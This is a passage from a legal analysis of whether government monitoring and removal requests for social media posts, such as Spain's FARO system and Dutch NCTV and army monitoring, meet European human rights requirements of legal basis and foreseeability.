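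Anyone may report a post, but it matters who does, because Article 10 restricts public authorities. Most shopkeepers would take a request to remove a poster from their window differently if it came from a police officer rather than a neighbour. OBERAXE also has priority channels that ordinary users lack. Most of the removals in July 2026 followed a priority notice, but this doesn't show how much the ministry's name mattered, because a priority notice also gives the platform a second chance to review the post. OBERAXE could measure the effect of the name by sending a random half of the second notices as an ordinary user.

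The government's best argument is that the platform decides, and platforms do refuse, as YouTube usually did in July. But the Strasbourg Court has held states responsible for private people's acts when officials helped carry them out. In *A. v France* (1993), a man offered to record a telephone call for the police, and a senior officer let him use an office, a telephone and a tape recorder. The Court found an interference because the police had made a "crucial contribution" to the recording. It reached the same result in *M.M. v the Netherlands* (2003), where the police had suggested that a woman record her calls and had connected the recorder to her telephone.

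Both were privacy cases, and the private person in each was helping the police with an investigation. A platform that enforces its own rules is more independent of the state. But if OBERAXE finds a post, reports it twice and gets it removed through a special channel, it is hard to deny that the ministry contributed a great deal to the removal.

Regulation also affects how freely a platform can decide. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can lose its protection from liability if it does not act quickly on a sufficiently clear notice of illegal content, and fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. OBERAXE cannot impose these fines, and most of its notices concern platform rules rather than illegal content. But the government it belongs to has other ways to influence platforms. In February 2026 Prime Minister Sánchez announced plans to make executives criminally liable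 if their platforms fail to remove illegal or hateful content. Platforms therefore have reason to take a Spanish ministry's notice seriously even without an explicit threat.

British judges considered a similar relationship in Butt's case, which included a challenge to government guidance for universities on visiting speakers. The High Court reasoned that universities made the final decision, so a speaker should challenge the university if it got the balance wrong. 1 Crown Office Row (2019), the chambers of the government's barristers, reports that Butt lost on four grounds of appeal and won on the fifth. The guidance had told universities not to let an event go ahead unless they were certain they could fully mitigate the risk of drawing people into terrorism. According to the Court of Appeal's press summary, *Butt (Appellant) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (Respondent)* (2019),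 this guidance was not balanced enough. The ruling was based on a British statute about free speech in universities rather than on the Convention, but it shows judges considering how official advice shapes a decision that formally belongs to somebody else.

Neither the Strasbourg Court nor the Court of Justice seems to have ruled on an informal request to remove a post. The nearest Strasbourg judgment may be *Google LLC and Others v Russia* (2025), which found that heavy fines on Google for failing to remove political and other content violated Article 10. Those demands carried penalties, so the judgment does not settle whether an informal request is an interference.

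### The Israeli ruling on voluntary requests

Israel's Supreme Court has ruled on the question more directly. The Cyber Unit in the State Attorney's Office sends platforms thousands of requests a year to remove posts it considers unlawful, and describes the process as voluntary. Adalah, which defends the rights of Israel's Arab minority, and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the court to stop the practice because no statute authorised it and the people who wrote the posts had no hearing.

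In April 2021 three judges unanimously rejected the petition. Justice Hanan Melcer, who wrote the main judgment, held that the petitioners had not provided enough of a factual basis to find that the unit infringed anyone's rights, given that the platforms made the final decisions. The judges still wanted a source of authority for the unit's work, and found it in the government's residual power to act where the law assigns a task to no other body. They also encouraged the state to consider specific legislation and more transparency.

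Under Israeli law the government's residual power does not normally allow it to infringe basic rights, so that power was enough here only because the petitioners had not proved an infringement. They could hardly prove one when authors did not know that the unit had reported them. The US Supreme Court dismissed a comparable case, *Murthy v Missouri* (2024), because the people suing could not sufficiently link the removal of their posts to particular officials.

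An author in the EU is slightly better placed. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post and, where relevant, to say that they acted on a notice of illegal content. Platforms have to identify the sender only where strictly necessary. If the platform cites its own rules instead, the author may learn even less. The Strasbourg Court's reasoning in *Glukhin* could then matter a great deal, because the judges did not hold missing records against the person who had no access to them.

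If an author can prove that a ministry's priority notice led to a post's removal, the better view is that the notice was an interference, because the ministry intended the removal and helped to cause it. The case is less clear for an ordinary notice, because the platform does not know that a public authority sent it, so official pressure cannot affect its decision. If the platform refuses to remove the post, the author's complaint is mainly about the record that the ministry keeps.

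### Evidence of chilling effects

A person whose post stays up may still write more cautiously next time. Courts disagree about how much proof of this chilling effect they need. In Butt's case, the High Court found "no convincing evidence" that the Prevent duty guidance had a general chilling effect, and no evidence that any university had withdrawn an invitation because of it. Butt had declined some invitations to spare the hosts embarrassment. *Prevent Duty Guidance withstands "clamorous" criticism* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2017) explains that the judge treated this as Butt's own choice.

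The Strasbourg Court often requires less evidence. In *Glukhin* it said only that using facial recognition to identify and arrest peaceful protesters "could have a chilling effect", and cited no behavioural study. In *Akçam v Turkey* (2011) it accepted that a historian's well-founded fear of prosecution was an interference. But the historian faced a criminal law, whereas most people whose posts FARO stores face no obvious penalty.

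Research only partly supports the idea that monitoring silences people. Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, ran an online experiment with 255 people in the United States. A randomly selected group read a reminder that the government might monitor their online activity. All participants then saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and said how willing they would be to react to it publicly. The reminder mainly affected people who thought surveillance was justified, making them less willing to speak when they believed that others disagreed with them. The experiment did not test whether people actually spoke less.

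Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Views fell abruptly, by about a quarter. This is a large effect, but it concerns reading rather than posting, and because the study was not a randomised experiment, other news may explain part of the fall. Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, found that the same revelations had little lasting effect on how people protected their privacy online.

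Harsher measures do not always silence other people either. Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, analysed more than 300 million tweets from around the time Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known critics. The prisoners posted less dissent after their release, but their followers posted more. A government could use this result to argue that monitoring does not reduce criticism overall, but that would be a poor defence against a claim by an individual critic who did fall silent.

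In court, studies like these can show that a claimed fear is plausible, but not that FARO silenced a particular applicant. None of them tested a public system that classifies posts and reports a few. An applicant would do better with evidence of their own, such as a withdrawn invitation or a clear change in what they posted after learning of an official label. OBERAXE could make better general evidence possible by giving researchers the list of channels and profiles that FARO follows and the dates staff added them. Researchers could then check whether those accounts posted less about migration after their owners learned of the monitoring, compared with similar accounts that FARO did not follow.

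## Which law authorises the monitoring

A state that keeps files on people's posts, or gets posts removed, needs a law that permits this and that the public can read.

### What counts as a law

The Strasbourg Court accepts law in various forms, including government decrees and, in *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979), English rules on contempt of court that judges had developed without a statute. But some rule must cover what the officials did. *Malone v United Kingdom* (1984) concerned, among other things, the Post Office's practice of supplying the police with records of the numbers people dialled. No English law prohibited this, but the Court still found a violation because, beyond "the simple absence of prohibition", there were no rules on when or how the authorities could do it.

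A state that monitors posts can usually cite one law that creates an agency and gives it a task, such as combating racism, and another that makes some speech a crime. Neither law settles whether the agency may search what people write, label and store it, or ask for its removal. Laws against theft do not let the police search houses, so the police have a separate power of search. Monitoring also needs its own legal power, which is often missing.

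In France, Article 154 of the finance act for 2020 allowed the tax and customs authorities to look for listed offences by collecting what people had made public on online platforms and analysing it by computer. It excluded facial recognition and set deadlines for deleting the data. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the article.

The public must also have access to the law that permits monitoring, although the state can keep its search terms secret. Russian police registered Sergey Shimovolos, who led a human rights organisation in Nizhniy Novgorod, in a "Surveillance Database" under the heading "human rights activists", and used it to track his train journeys. The ministerial order governing the database was unpublished. In *Shimovolos v Russia* (2011), the Strasbourg Court found a violation of Article 8, partly because the public could not find out why the police registered people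 or how long they kept the data.

### The Dutch counter-terrorism coordinator

Within five months, the Dutch newspaper *NRC* revealed two monitoring operations in which an agency had a task but no adequate legal basis for carrying it out. The larger one belonged to the National Coordinator for Security and Counterterrorism (NCTV), an office in the justice ministry that is not an intelligence service. The NCTV had monitored the internet since 2006, and from 2009 its analysts read Twitter and Facebook through accounts under an invented name. According to Universiteit Leiden (2021), *NRC* found that staff had secretly followed hundreds of political campaigners, religious leaders and activists. The NCTV also sometimes gave local authorities assessments of named individuals, based partly on what it had read online.

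The minister defended the work in a letter to parliament of 12 April 2021, *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2021). He wrote that the analysts had looked only at public material and that the accounts had never joined a conversation. He cited Article 50 of the ministry's organisation decree as the legal basis, which gives the NCTV the job of promoting the identification and analysis of threats. That decree is based on another decree about the organisation of central government, which is based on the article of the constitution that provides for ministries. All three concern how the government arranges its own offices, and someone whose posts the NCTV was reading could not have learned from them that it might do so.

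The minister also cited the right to security in Article 5 of the Convention, but Article 5 is about arrest and detention. Even a clear duty to prevent terrorism would not establish which office may monitor whom.

The same letter disclosed that an internal review had already found the NCTV's research "legally vulnerable" where it involved personal data. The NCTV stopped using the invented accounts after the *NRC* report and suspended its assessments of individuals. In July 2021 the minister suspended the NCTV's use of social media as well.

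The government's first bill would largely have legalised the existing practice, including short analyses of what individuals had said. The government narrowed the bill after criticism from the Council of State, which advises on legislation, and the national human rights institute. The resulting *Wet coördinatie terrorismebestrijding en nationale veiligheid* (Eerste Kamer, 2023) took effect on 4 June 2025. It lets the NCTV analyse trends from public sources and process political opinions where necessary, but prohibits research aimed at persons or organisations. For online sources, the NCTV may not use tools that collect, analyse and combine personal data on the basis of profiling, and it must normally delete personal data from those sources within a year. It also may not tell another authority that someone's statements connect that person with a trend.

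FARO would not fit easily under this Act. Following chosen profiles looks a lot like research aimed at persons, though OBERAXE could reply that it studies the posts rather than the people who write them.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's report *Toezicht op de coördinatietaak van de NCTV*, which reached parliament in April 2026, found that the NCTV had continued some work without an adequate basis until the Act took effect, because it thought stopping would endanger national security. By then the NCTV had finished descriptions for only 15 of its 26 priority work processes. The inspectorate rated the risk of unlawful conduct as medium to high. It also noted that the Act has few safeguards for information about organisations, although unlawful research into organisations was one of the reasons for passing it.

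### An army unit that deployed itself

The other operation was the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC), which the Dutch army set up in March 2020 to track the effects of the pandemic and test new ways of using information. It produced 87 reports in eight months. The early ones covered hospital capacity. Later ones covered food banks, arson attacks on 5G masts and theories about Bill Gates, and one previewed a demonstration in The Hague against the pandemic measures. Its mailing list peaked at 94 recipients. The defence minister halted the work in November 2020, shortly after *NRC* reported on it, and apologised in May 2021 to the people whose statements the unit had collected.

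*Grondslag gezocht* ("legal basis sought"), an independent committee's report published in January 2023 (Onderzoekscommissie LIMC), found that the army had a legal basis for setting up the unit but none for what the unit then did. The army had treated these as a single question. The unit's activities would have lacked a legal basis even if it had processed no personal data. Under the Dutch constitution the government has supreme authority over the armed forces, so the army may help civil authorities only after a formal request and with the government's approval. Army lawyers had warned of serious problems, but their commanders did not take the warnings seriously enough.

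The committee found no sign that the analysts had searched for particular people or kept profiles. Most of the personal data stayed inside a media monitoring tool, though some reports included political views that individuals had expressed in the news. The LIMC was therefore less intrusive than the NCTV, but it was still unlawful. However, the finding that personal data made no difference depends on a rule about the armed forces, so it does not directly apply to a civilian ministry such as OBERAXE's.

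A law for the army is still pending. In June 2026 the government submitted the *Wet op de defensiegereedheid* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), a bill on military readiness. Article 2.1 would make it a public task to gather knowledge about the army's "operational environment", which the bill defines as having physical, virtual and cognitive dimensions. The cognitive dimension presumably includes what people believe, so the task could be very wide. Stop Wapenhandel (2025), a campaign group, objected that an earlier draft would allow targeted research into people who endanger the army's readiness. In September 2026 the defence ministry was still answering a parliamentary committee's questions about the bill (1848.nl, 2026).

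Dutch officials and inspectors based their conclusions on the constitution and data-protection law. No Strasbourg judgment forced these changes, so the two cases do not bind Spain or Britain. Dutch courts have also required a sufficient legal basis in other contexts. The Council of Europe's *Table of domestic caselaw* (2025) includes an appeal ruling on people whom the Rotterdam police had designated as safety risks and could search without immediate suspicion. The judges accepted the purpose but held that the law did not sufficiently provide for the measure.

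### What Spain and Britain can cite

OBERAXE's note on FARO cites the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, the Digital Services Act and a recommendation by the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission, from which it takes its definition of hate speech. It does not cite a Spanish law that permits the monitoring. The code is voluntary and the recommendation is not binding. The ministry obtained the software through an agreement with LaLiga, the football league, but that agreement cannot give it legal powers.

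Article 71 of Spain's Organic Law 4/2000, on the rights of foreigners, gives OBERAXE functions of "study and analysis" and lets it propose action against racism. Article 510 of the criminal code punishes incitement to hatred. The criminal procedure act requires officials to report crimes they learn of through their work, which covers OBERAXE's referrals to the prosecutor. None of these laws mentions searching people's posts or asking a company to remove them.

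The government could argue that nobody can study racism today without reading social media, and that a law setting a general task is enough to authorise a mild interference. The Strasbourg Court requires less detailed law when the intrusion is smaller. In *Uzun v Germany* (2010), it accepted a general clause on "special technical means" of surveillance as the basis for tracking a suspect by GPS. But that clause, unlike Article 71, was about surveillance. Article 71 would be a reasonable basis for counting posts without keeping names. It is much harder to read it as permission to store labelled posts from chosen profiles, and harder still to read it as a power to send notices to TikTok.

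Britain has even less law to cite. No statute appears to set up the National Security Online Information Team or define what it may search for, and the government does not seem to have published a specific legal basis for its data platform. The government presumably relies on ministers' general freedom to do what the law does not forbid, and on a provision in the Data Protection Act 2018 that covers processing necessary for a department's functions. After *Malone*, that freedom would not be enough to authorise an interference with rights, and the provision does not define the department's functions.

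In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 allows certain public bodies to authorise covert surveillance for a specific investigation or operation. Repeatedly checking one person's posts in secret may require such authorisation. The Act was not written for software that searches by topic. The Online Safety Act 2023 gives its main powers over platforms to the regulator, Ofcom, not to this unit.

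### Platform rules as the "law"

When OBERAXE reports a lawful post for breaking a platform's rules, it judges the post against a private contract, and it is unclear whether that contract could count as the law that Article 10 requires.

There is a reasonable case for treating platform rules as law. Anyone can read them, users accept them when they join, and they are often more detailed than a criminal code. The Strasbourg Court has also accepted as law some rules that no parliament wrote. In *Barthold v Germany* (1985), these were the professional advertising rules applied to a Hamburg vet over a newspaper interview. In *Casado Coca v Spain* (1994), they were the Spanish Bar's advertising rules. Platform rules also have some support in legislation, since Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish them in clear language and to respect users' freedom of expression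 when applying them.

But the vets and the lawyers made their rules under powers the state had given them, and no legislature has given TikTok the power to make rules on political speech. A platform can rewrite its rules for commercial reasons, and may ban a post that another platform allows. More importantly, the contract is between the author and the platform, so it can allow Instagram to delete a post without giving a ministry any authority to ask for the deletion. If officials could rely on platform rules, they could also widen their powers by persuading a platform to tighten those rules, without a vote in parliament.

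A legislature can answer most of the objections, as the EU did for its police agency, Europol. Article 4(1)(m) of the Europol Regulation lets the agency refer content that promotes or facilitates listed crimes, including racism and xenophobia, to platforms for "voluntary consideration" under their own terms. A published law therefore authorises the request and limits it to content connected with crime. OBERAXE, Spain's observatory on racism and xenophobia, cites no equivalent Spanish law, and even a power like Europol's would not cover a lawful post with no connection to a crime.

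### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 9, one of its three articles on requests to remove content, covers orders from courts and administrative authorities to act against specific illegal content. An order must identify the law that empowers the authority, explain why the content is illegal and include information on how to challenge the order. The platform must inform the content's author of the order. According to recital 31, the Act does not itself provide the legal basis for these orders, so the power to issue them must come from another law.

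None of this applies to OBERAXE, because it sends requests rather than orders. A ministry that formally orders a removal has to name its legal basis and tell the author how to object, but a ministry that only requests one does neither, even when it uses a channel that platforms usually heed.

Article 16 requires platforms to let "any individual or entity", including a ministry, notify them of content they consider illegal. Platforms must provide the form and deal with the notices they receive. This duty does not mean that national law allows a ministry to send notices, so Article 16 does not give OBERAXE the permission it needs.

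Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to notices from formally designated trusted flaggers. A national regulator awards this status to bodies with expertise in detecting illegal content, and public bodies can qualify, according to recital 61. A trusted flagger must be independent of platforms, but the article does not require it to be independent of the government. It must publish a yearly report on its notices and can lose its status if too many notices are inaccurate. These checks are useful, but they regulate how a body sends notices and do not authorise a ministry to search for posts.

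All three articles concern illegal content, which Article 3 defines as content that does not comply with EU law or the law of a member state. They do not cover a lawful post that breaks only a platform's rules. OBERAXE did not say how many of its 2024 notices concerned illegal posts, so outsiders cannot tell what share the Act would cover.

### Data-protection rules on political opinions

Data-protection law comes closest to requiring a law that authorises monitoring. Article 6 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a public body to process personal data when necessary for a public task, but EU or national law must lay down the basis for the processing. Article 8 of Spain's data-protection act is stricter because it requires the body's competence to come from a rule with the rank of a statute. Its Article 31 also requires public bodies to publish an inventory of their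 processing, with the legal basis for each entry. OBERAXE's note does not cite an inventory entry for FARO.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions, with some exceptions. OBERAXE would probably rely on the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", which fits an open post on X reasonably well. But this exception only lifts the Article 9 ban, so OBERAXE still needs a legal basis under Article 6. It is also doubtful whether the exception covers the label that officials add. Another exception, for substantial public interest, requires a law with specific safeguards. The Dutch parliament used that exception when it allowed the NCTV to process political opinions.

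Spain's Constitutional Court has applied this requirement to the collection of political opinions online. In 2019 it unanimously struck down a provision that let political parties collect such opinions from websites for their campaigns, because parliament had not specified the public interest it served or put adequate safeguards in the statute. OBERAXE is not a party and collects posts for another purpose, but no provision expressly authorises it to do so.

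Regulators can act without waiting for a court when monitoring lacks a legal basis. In February 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined the city of Delft over an analysis of the local Islamic community. In *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), it found that the city had no adequate legal basis for using the personal data and no exception allowing it to use the sensitive data. Other Dutch municipalities had received a warning years earlier, when the interior minister told parliament that the law allowed them only non-systematic online monitoring, and only if they identified themselves (Euronews, 2021).

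### The AI Act and the Framework Convention

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III. FARO probably falls outside that list, although a few entries come close to covering it. Point 6 includes profiling people in the detection or investigation of crime, but only by or for law enforcement authorities. OBERAXE is not one, although a police force that used similar software to profile suspects would be covered. Point 7, on migration, deals with matters such as asylum applications and border checks, not what residents write about migrants. Point 8 includes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, which is not FARO's stated purpose.

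Such a force's duties would include human oversight and an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. The EU has postponed the starting date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring systems they already use into compliance. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would include a monitoring tool run only for national security.

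The EU AI Act does not make a system lawful by listing it as high-risk. Annex III covers police and migration systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law, and under recital 63 the high-risk label should not be read as permission. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans software that infers a person's political opinions from biometric data such as a face, but not software that infers them from what the person wrote.

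The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, covers the use of AI by public authorities. Article 5 requires parties to protect democratic processes, including people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely, and Article 14 requires remedies for violations of human rights. The EU and Britain signed on the first day, but the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and binds only the parties that have ratified it.

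Parties need not apply the Framework Convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. A state that ratified the Convention would take on duties about how it uses a system like FARO, but it would still need a power in its own law to run one.

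## What foreseeability means in European case law

The Convention also requires the law to be foreseeable. Even a statute that expressly allowed OBERAXE to search posts and request removals would not be enough if nobody could tell which posts it covered.

### The Sunday Times formula

The Strasbourg Court set out this standard in *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979). The newspaper had prepared an article examining evidence that Distillers, which sold thalidomide in Britain, had been negligent. The drug caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. Families were still suing the company, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, banned the article as a contempt of court.

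According to the Strasbourg Court, a rule is not "law" unless it is precise enough "to enable the citizen to regulate his conduct". People must be able to foresee the consequences of an action "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances". But the Court has accepted that absolute certainty is unattainable and that a very rigid law could not keep up with changing circumstances. Many laws are therefore vague to some extent, and courts work out their meaning by applying them. A law can be foreseeable even if an ordinary reader would need a lawyer to understand it.

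The outcome shows how much legal uncertainty this standard allows. Some of the Law Lords objected to the article because it would put pressure on Distillers to settle, others because it prejudged an issue that a court had yet to decide. The newspaper argued that the rule against prejudging was new. The Strasbourg Court had "certain doubts" about how precisely English law had formulated that rule, but it found support for it in older authorities, including a judgment from 1889. The editor had also stated that lawyers considered this article different from the paper's earlier ones. The Court concluded that the newspaper could foresee "a risk" of breaking the rule. The newspaper still won, by eleven votes to nine, because the Court found that the ban was not necessary.

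Evrigenis (1979), one of the judges in the majority in *The Sunday Times v. the United Kingdom (No. 1)*, disagreed on this point in a separate opinion and thought that the ban was not "prescribed by law". The objection is serious because a risk is much easier to foresee than a consequence. A cautious writer can foresee a risk under almost any vague law, and can foresee more of them as the law gets vaguer.

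### Denigrating the Turkish nation

In *Altuğ Taner Akçam v. Turkey* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found Article 301 of the Turkish criminal code too vague even for this fairly relaxed test. The article punished anyone who publicly denigrated "Turkishness". Taner Akçam, a historian, had described the mass killing of Armenians in 1915 as genocide. In 2006 he criticised the prosecution of the journalist Hrant Dink under Article 301 and, in solidarity, asked prosecutors to charge him too. They investigated him but brought no charges.

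Turkey's Court of Cassation had defined Turkishness as all of the nation's values, including its "human, religious and historical values", its language, its feelings and its traditions. Almost any serious criticism of a country's past would seem to offend at least one of these. Even the Turkish court that acquitted the novelist Elif Şafak in 2006 said the legislature should define the term's limits.

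In 2008 parliament replaced "Turkishness" with "the Turkish nation", cut the maximum sentence from three years to two, and required the justice minister's permission for each investigation. The Strasbourg Court still found the terms "too wide and vague", because any opinion that offended, shocked or disturbed someone could lead to a criminal investigation. Turkish courts gave the new term the same meaning as the old one. The government pointed out that by November 2009 the ministry had granted only 80 of 1,025 requests to prosecute, but this did not persuade the Court, because a change of policy or government could lead the ministry to grant permission it now refuses.

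The government's figures support this conclusion. Between 2003 and 2007, proceedings under Article 301 and its predecessor produced 744 convictions and 1,142 acquittals. Acquittals can have many causes, but with more acquittals than convictions, a historian had little chance of predicting the result of a prosecution.

The ruling on ministerial permission is also relevant to FARO. OBERAXE reports very few of the posts its software detects, and a Spanish government could cite this restraint in its defence. But the restraint does not make a broad category more precise, and the next minister could abandon it.

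### An app for spoiled ballots

The European Court of Human Rights is stricter when the speaker is a political party and a vote is near. The leading judgment is *Magyar Kétfarkú Kutya Párt v. Hungary* (2020), from the Grand Chamber, the seventeen-judge panel that gives the Court's most authoritative rulings. The case is named after the Hungarian Two-Tailed Dog Party, a satirical party.

In 2016 the Hungarian government called a referendum on whether the EU should be able to order the settlement of non-Hungarians in Hungary without parliament's consent. It put up billboards that linked migrants to terrorism and sexual harassment. The party responded with its own billboards, one of which said that the average Hungarian was more likely to see a UFO than a refugee. The party considered the referendum an abuse of a democratic institution and urged people to spoil their ballots.

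Three days before the vote, the party released a phone app called "Cast an invalid ballot". Users could anonymously share a photograph of their ballot paper, or of whatever they were doing instead of voting, and add a comment. The app worked only with the rear camera, so nobody could take a selfie with a ballot. Neither the party nor the developer could trace the phones. Users shared 3,894 photographs.

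Somebody complained, and the next day the National Election Commission decided that the app infringed the fairness and secrecy of the vote, and a principle that people must exercise their rights "in accordance with their purpose". The party challenged the decision and kept the app running. After the referendum, the Commission fined the party 832,500 forints, about €2,700.

The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, rejected most of the Commission's reasoning. It held that anonymous photographs did not breach the secrecy of the ballot, that the app had no material effect on the fairness of the referendum, and that no law prohibited photographing a ballot paper. But it also held that the purpose of a ballot paper was to answer the question put to the vote, so using one for anything else broke the principle about purpose. The Kúria upheld the finding against the party on that ground alone and cut the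 fine to 100,000 forints, a little over €300.

The principle was in a published statute, so the party could easily have found it. The Grand Chamber asked whether the party knew or ought to have known, with legal advice if necessary, that its app would breach the principle. By sixteen votes to one, the judges found the law too uncertain. Hungary's Constitutional Court had noted in 2008 that the statute contained no definition of the principle, no criteria and no examples, and had thought it impossible to set general criteria. The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, had once applied the principle to a campaign film in which monkeys spoke with the voices of two candidates, because it considered this dehumanising. Hungarian courts had at least tied the principle to some harmful consequence, such as an infringement of other people's rights, but no authority established what harm the app had caused.

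The government's best argument was that the Election Commission had published guidelines in 2014 telling voters not to photograph their ballots. Anyone who read them would have known that the Commission disapproved. But the guidelines were not legally binding, and the Kúria called them irrelevant. It did so only after the referendum, so the party could not have known beforehand how much weight the court would give them.

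Hungarian authorities had apparently never applied the principle to an app like this one. The Grand Chamber did not count that against them, since every rule must be applied for a first time. But it required the law to be more precise because of the political setting. Unpredictable readings of electoral law damage voters' confidence in the result, and opinions need to circulate freely before a vote, with parties playing an essential part in that debate. When a state restricts a party's speech in an election or referendum, the law must therefore be foreseeable enough to rule out "any arbitrariness".

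Judge Dedov, the only dissenter, thought the case was really about a campaign to make people spoil their ballots. In his view, the campaign showed disrespect for democratic decision-making, and the party could have foreseen that the authorities would react. But a party can foresee that officials will be angry without foreseeing that it is breaking a rule. The Kúria had objected to the photographs, not to the call for invalid votes.

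A Spanish party could rely on this judgment if OBERAXE had one of the party's posts removed in the weeks before a general election. An individual voter could also rely on it, because its remarks about the free circulation of opinions before a vote cover everyone. The voter's argument would be weaker, though, because the Grand Chamber applied its strictest standard to a party.

### What people must be able to foresee about surveillance

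Foreseeability has a different meaning when the state watches people in secret. In *Malone v United Kingdom* (1984), police had intercepted a telephone call of James Malone, an antiques dealer they suspected of handling stolen goods. The British government argued that the *Sunday Times* standard did not suit telephone tapping, because the law on interception does not set rules for how people should behave.

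The Strasbourg Court partly agreed. The law need not let people foresee when the police are likely to listen, because they could then adapt their behaviour and make the tapping useless. But it must give them an adequate indication of "the circumstances in which and the conditions on which" the authorities may listen.

The Court found a violation because nobody could say with reasonable certainty which parts of the British interception system were legal rules and which parts the government could change at will. The government had published its procedures and statistics, and a minister approved interceptions by warrant. But the government had twice widened the meaning of "serious crime", one of the conditions for a warrant, without going back to Parliament. The Court used the same version of foreseeability in *Shimovolos v Russia*, the 2011 case about a police database of activists.

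*The Quality of Law* (Van der Sloot, 2020) describes how the European Court of Human Rights gradually turned its old doctrine that laws must be accessible and foreseeable into a way to review legislation itself, above all in privacy cases. The Court normally examines only how the authorities applied a law to a particular applicant. In some mass surveillance cases since late 2015, there was no individual decision to examine, so the Court checked the law against a list of minimum requirements, which mostly concern safeguards against abuse.

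### Which version applies to public posts

FARO monitors people openly, using criteria that OBERAXE has only partly disclosed. A government would probably prefer the *Malone* version of foreseeability, because it would then have to explain only when and on what conditions it may monitor posts, not which words in a post will lead to adverse consequences.

A state cannot get the easier standard just by calling its conduct surveillance and relying on Article 8, which protects private life. *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1983) concerned prisoners' letters, which both Article 8 and Article 10 can protect. The judges read the legality requirement the same way in both articles, because otherwise they could reach different conclusions about the same interference. *Malone* distinguishes between laws by their purpose, and a law meant to restrict what people do has to let them know what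 to avoid.

The *Malone* version of foreseeability seems right for collecting and storing posts. People should be able to learn from the law what kinds of posts officials may record and for what purpose, but officials need not warn each author. But a request to remove a post targets particular words, so the author should have been able to find out beforehand that those words could lead to removal, as *Sunday Times* requires.

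Which version of the foreseeability requirement applies to a label should depend on what officials do with it. If the label only feeds a statistic, the *Malone* version is enough. But OBERAXE selects the posts it reports from those that FARO has labelled as hate speech, so the label helps to decide whose posts staff may report, and the stricter version should apply to it too. The Strasbourg Court does not seem to have ruled on this, and a government could reasonably reply that staff read each post before deciding to report it.

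If OBERAXE published its search terms, people would avoid them. This justifies keeping the search terms secret. It does not justify keeping the definitions of the categories secret, since the police still catch criminals even though criminal codes are public.

FARO would have difficulty meeting either version of the test. OBERAXE's note on the method explains the categories fairly well, but it is not a law. It is headed "version 1", and OBERAXE can presumably revise it whenever it likes. In this respect it resembles the Hungarian guidelines and the British tapping procedures. Spain could fix much of the problem without writing every detail into a statute, because the Strasbourg Court accepts that binding rules of lower rank can supply some of the precision. If a statute authorised the monitoring, a published decree defining the categories might be enough.

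### Three labels

"Incitement to violence" comes closest to meeting the *Sunday Times* standard. Someone who writes "burn the migrant centre down tonight" can tell that the term covers their post. "Somebody ought to burn it down" is harder to classify, but the Grand Chamber accepted in the Hungarian case that doubt about borderline facts does not by itself make a rule unforeseeable.

The label becomes unpredictable when officials extend it from calls for violence to sympathy with violent groups. *Bozan c. Turchia*, an Italian database's summary of a 2020 judgment, concerns a man convicted of propaganda and hate speech in favour of an illegal armed organisation to which he did not belong. The Strasbourg Court found that the Turkish law was too broad to protect reliably against arbitrary prosecution, and that the way the authorities applied it did not fix this. Spain's Article 510 also goes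 beyond violence, covering direct or indirect incitement to hatred, hostility or discrimination. It is much harder to tell what counts as "indirect" incitement or "hostility" than what counts as a call for violence.

OBERAXE refers to a definition of "hate speech" that the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission adopted in 2015. It covers advocating or inciting hatred or denigration of a person or group because of characteristics such as race, religion or national origin. It also covers insults, threats, "negative stereotyping" and stigmatisation, and any justification of these. The list of characteristics is expressly non-exhaustive.

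Much of the anti-racism commission's definition is clear. In *Vejdeland v Sweden* (2012), which concerned homophobic leaflets left in school lockers, the Strasbourg Court accepted that a law against expressing contempt for a group because of its sexual orientation was foreseeable. "Negative stereotyping" is much less clear. It could include a joke about humourless Germans, or a claim that migrants from a certain country commit more crime, which might be accurate. The commission recommended criminal penalties only for the most serious cases, along with education and counter-speech, and did not propose banning everything in the definition. Authors therefore cannot tell from the definition which posts a state may try to have removed.

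OBERAXE's stricter category for the posts it reports helps a little, but it also covers breaches of platform rules, which differ between the five platforms. The confusion over which posts are "reportable" continued in 2026. OBERAXE (2026) used the word for every post that FARO detected in March, but its May bulletin described the total as hate speech and discriminatory narratives. An author can hardly be expected to know which posts are reportable if the ministry's own bulletins are inconsistent.

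"Polarisation", which HODIO is supposed to measure, is the least predictable of these labels. The government does not seem to have published a legal definition. The word ordinarily describes how far apart groups in a society are, whereas "threatening" can describe a single sentence. Whether a post drives people apart depends on who reads it and how they respond, which its author does not control. The invented post saying that the only parasites work in the ministry does not incite violence, and civil servants are not one of FARO's target groups. But an official could easily call it polarising, and could say the same of most election speeches.

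OBERAXE explains "discriminatory narratives" in more detail, but its explanation places some posts in this category because their target or motive is unclear. With most rules, doubt arises only in borderline cases. Here, doubt is a reason for applying the label, and authors cannot predict from their own intentions how someone else will resolve it. Those who support an "anti-immigration" policy also have to predict whether it violates human rights, a question on which judges often disagree.

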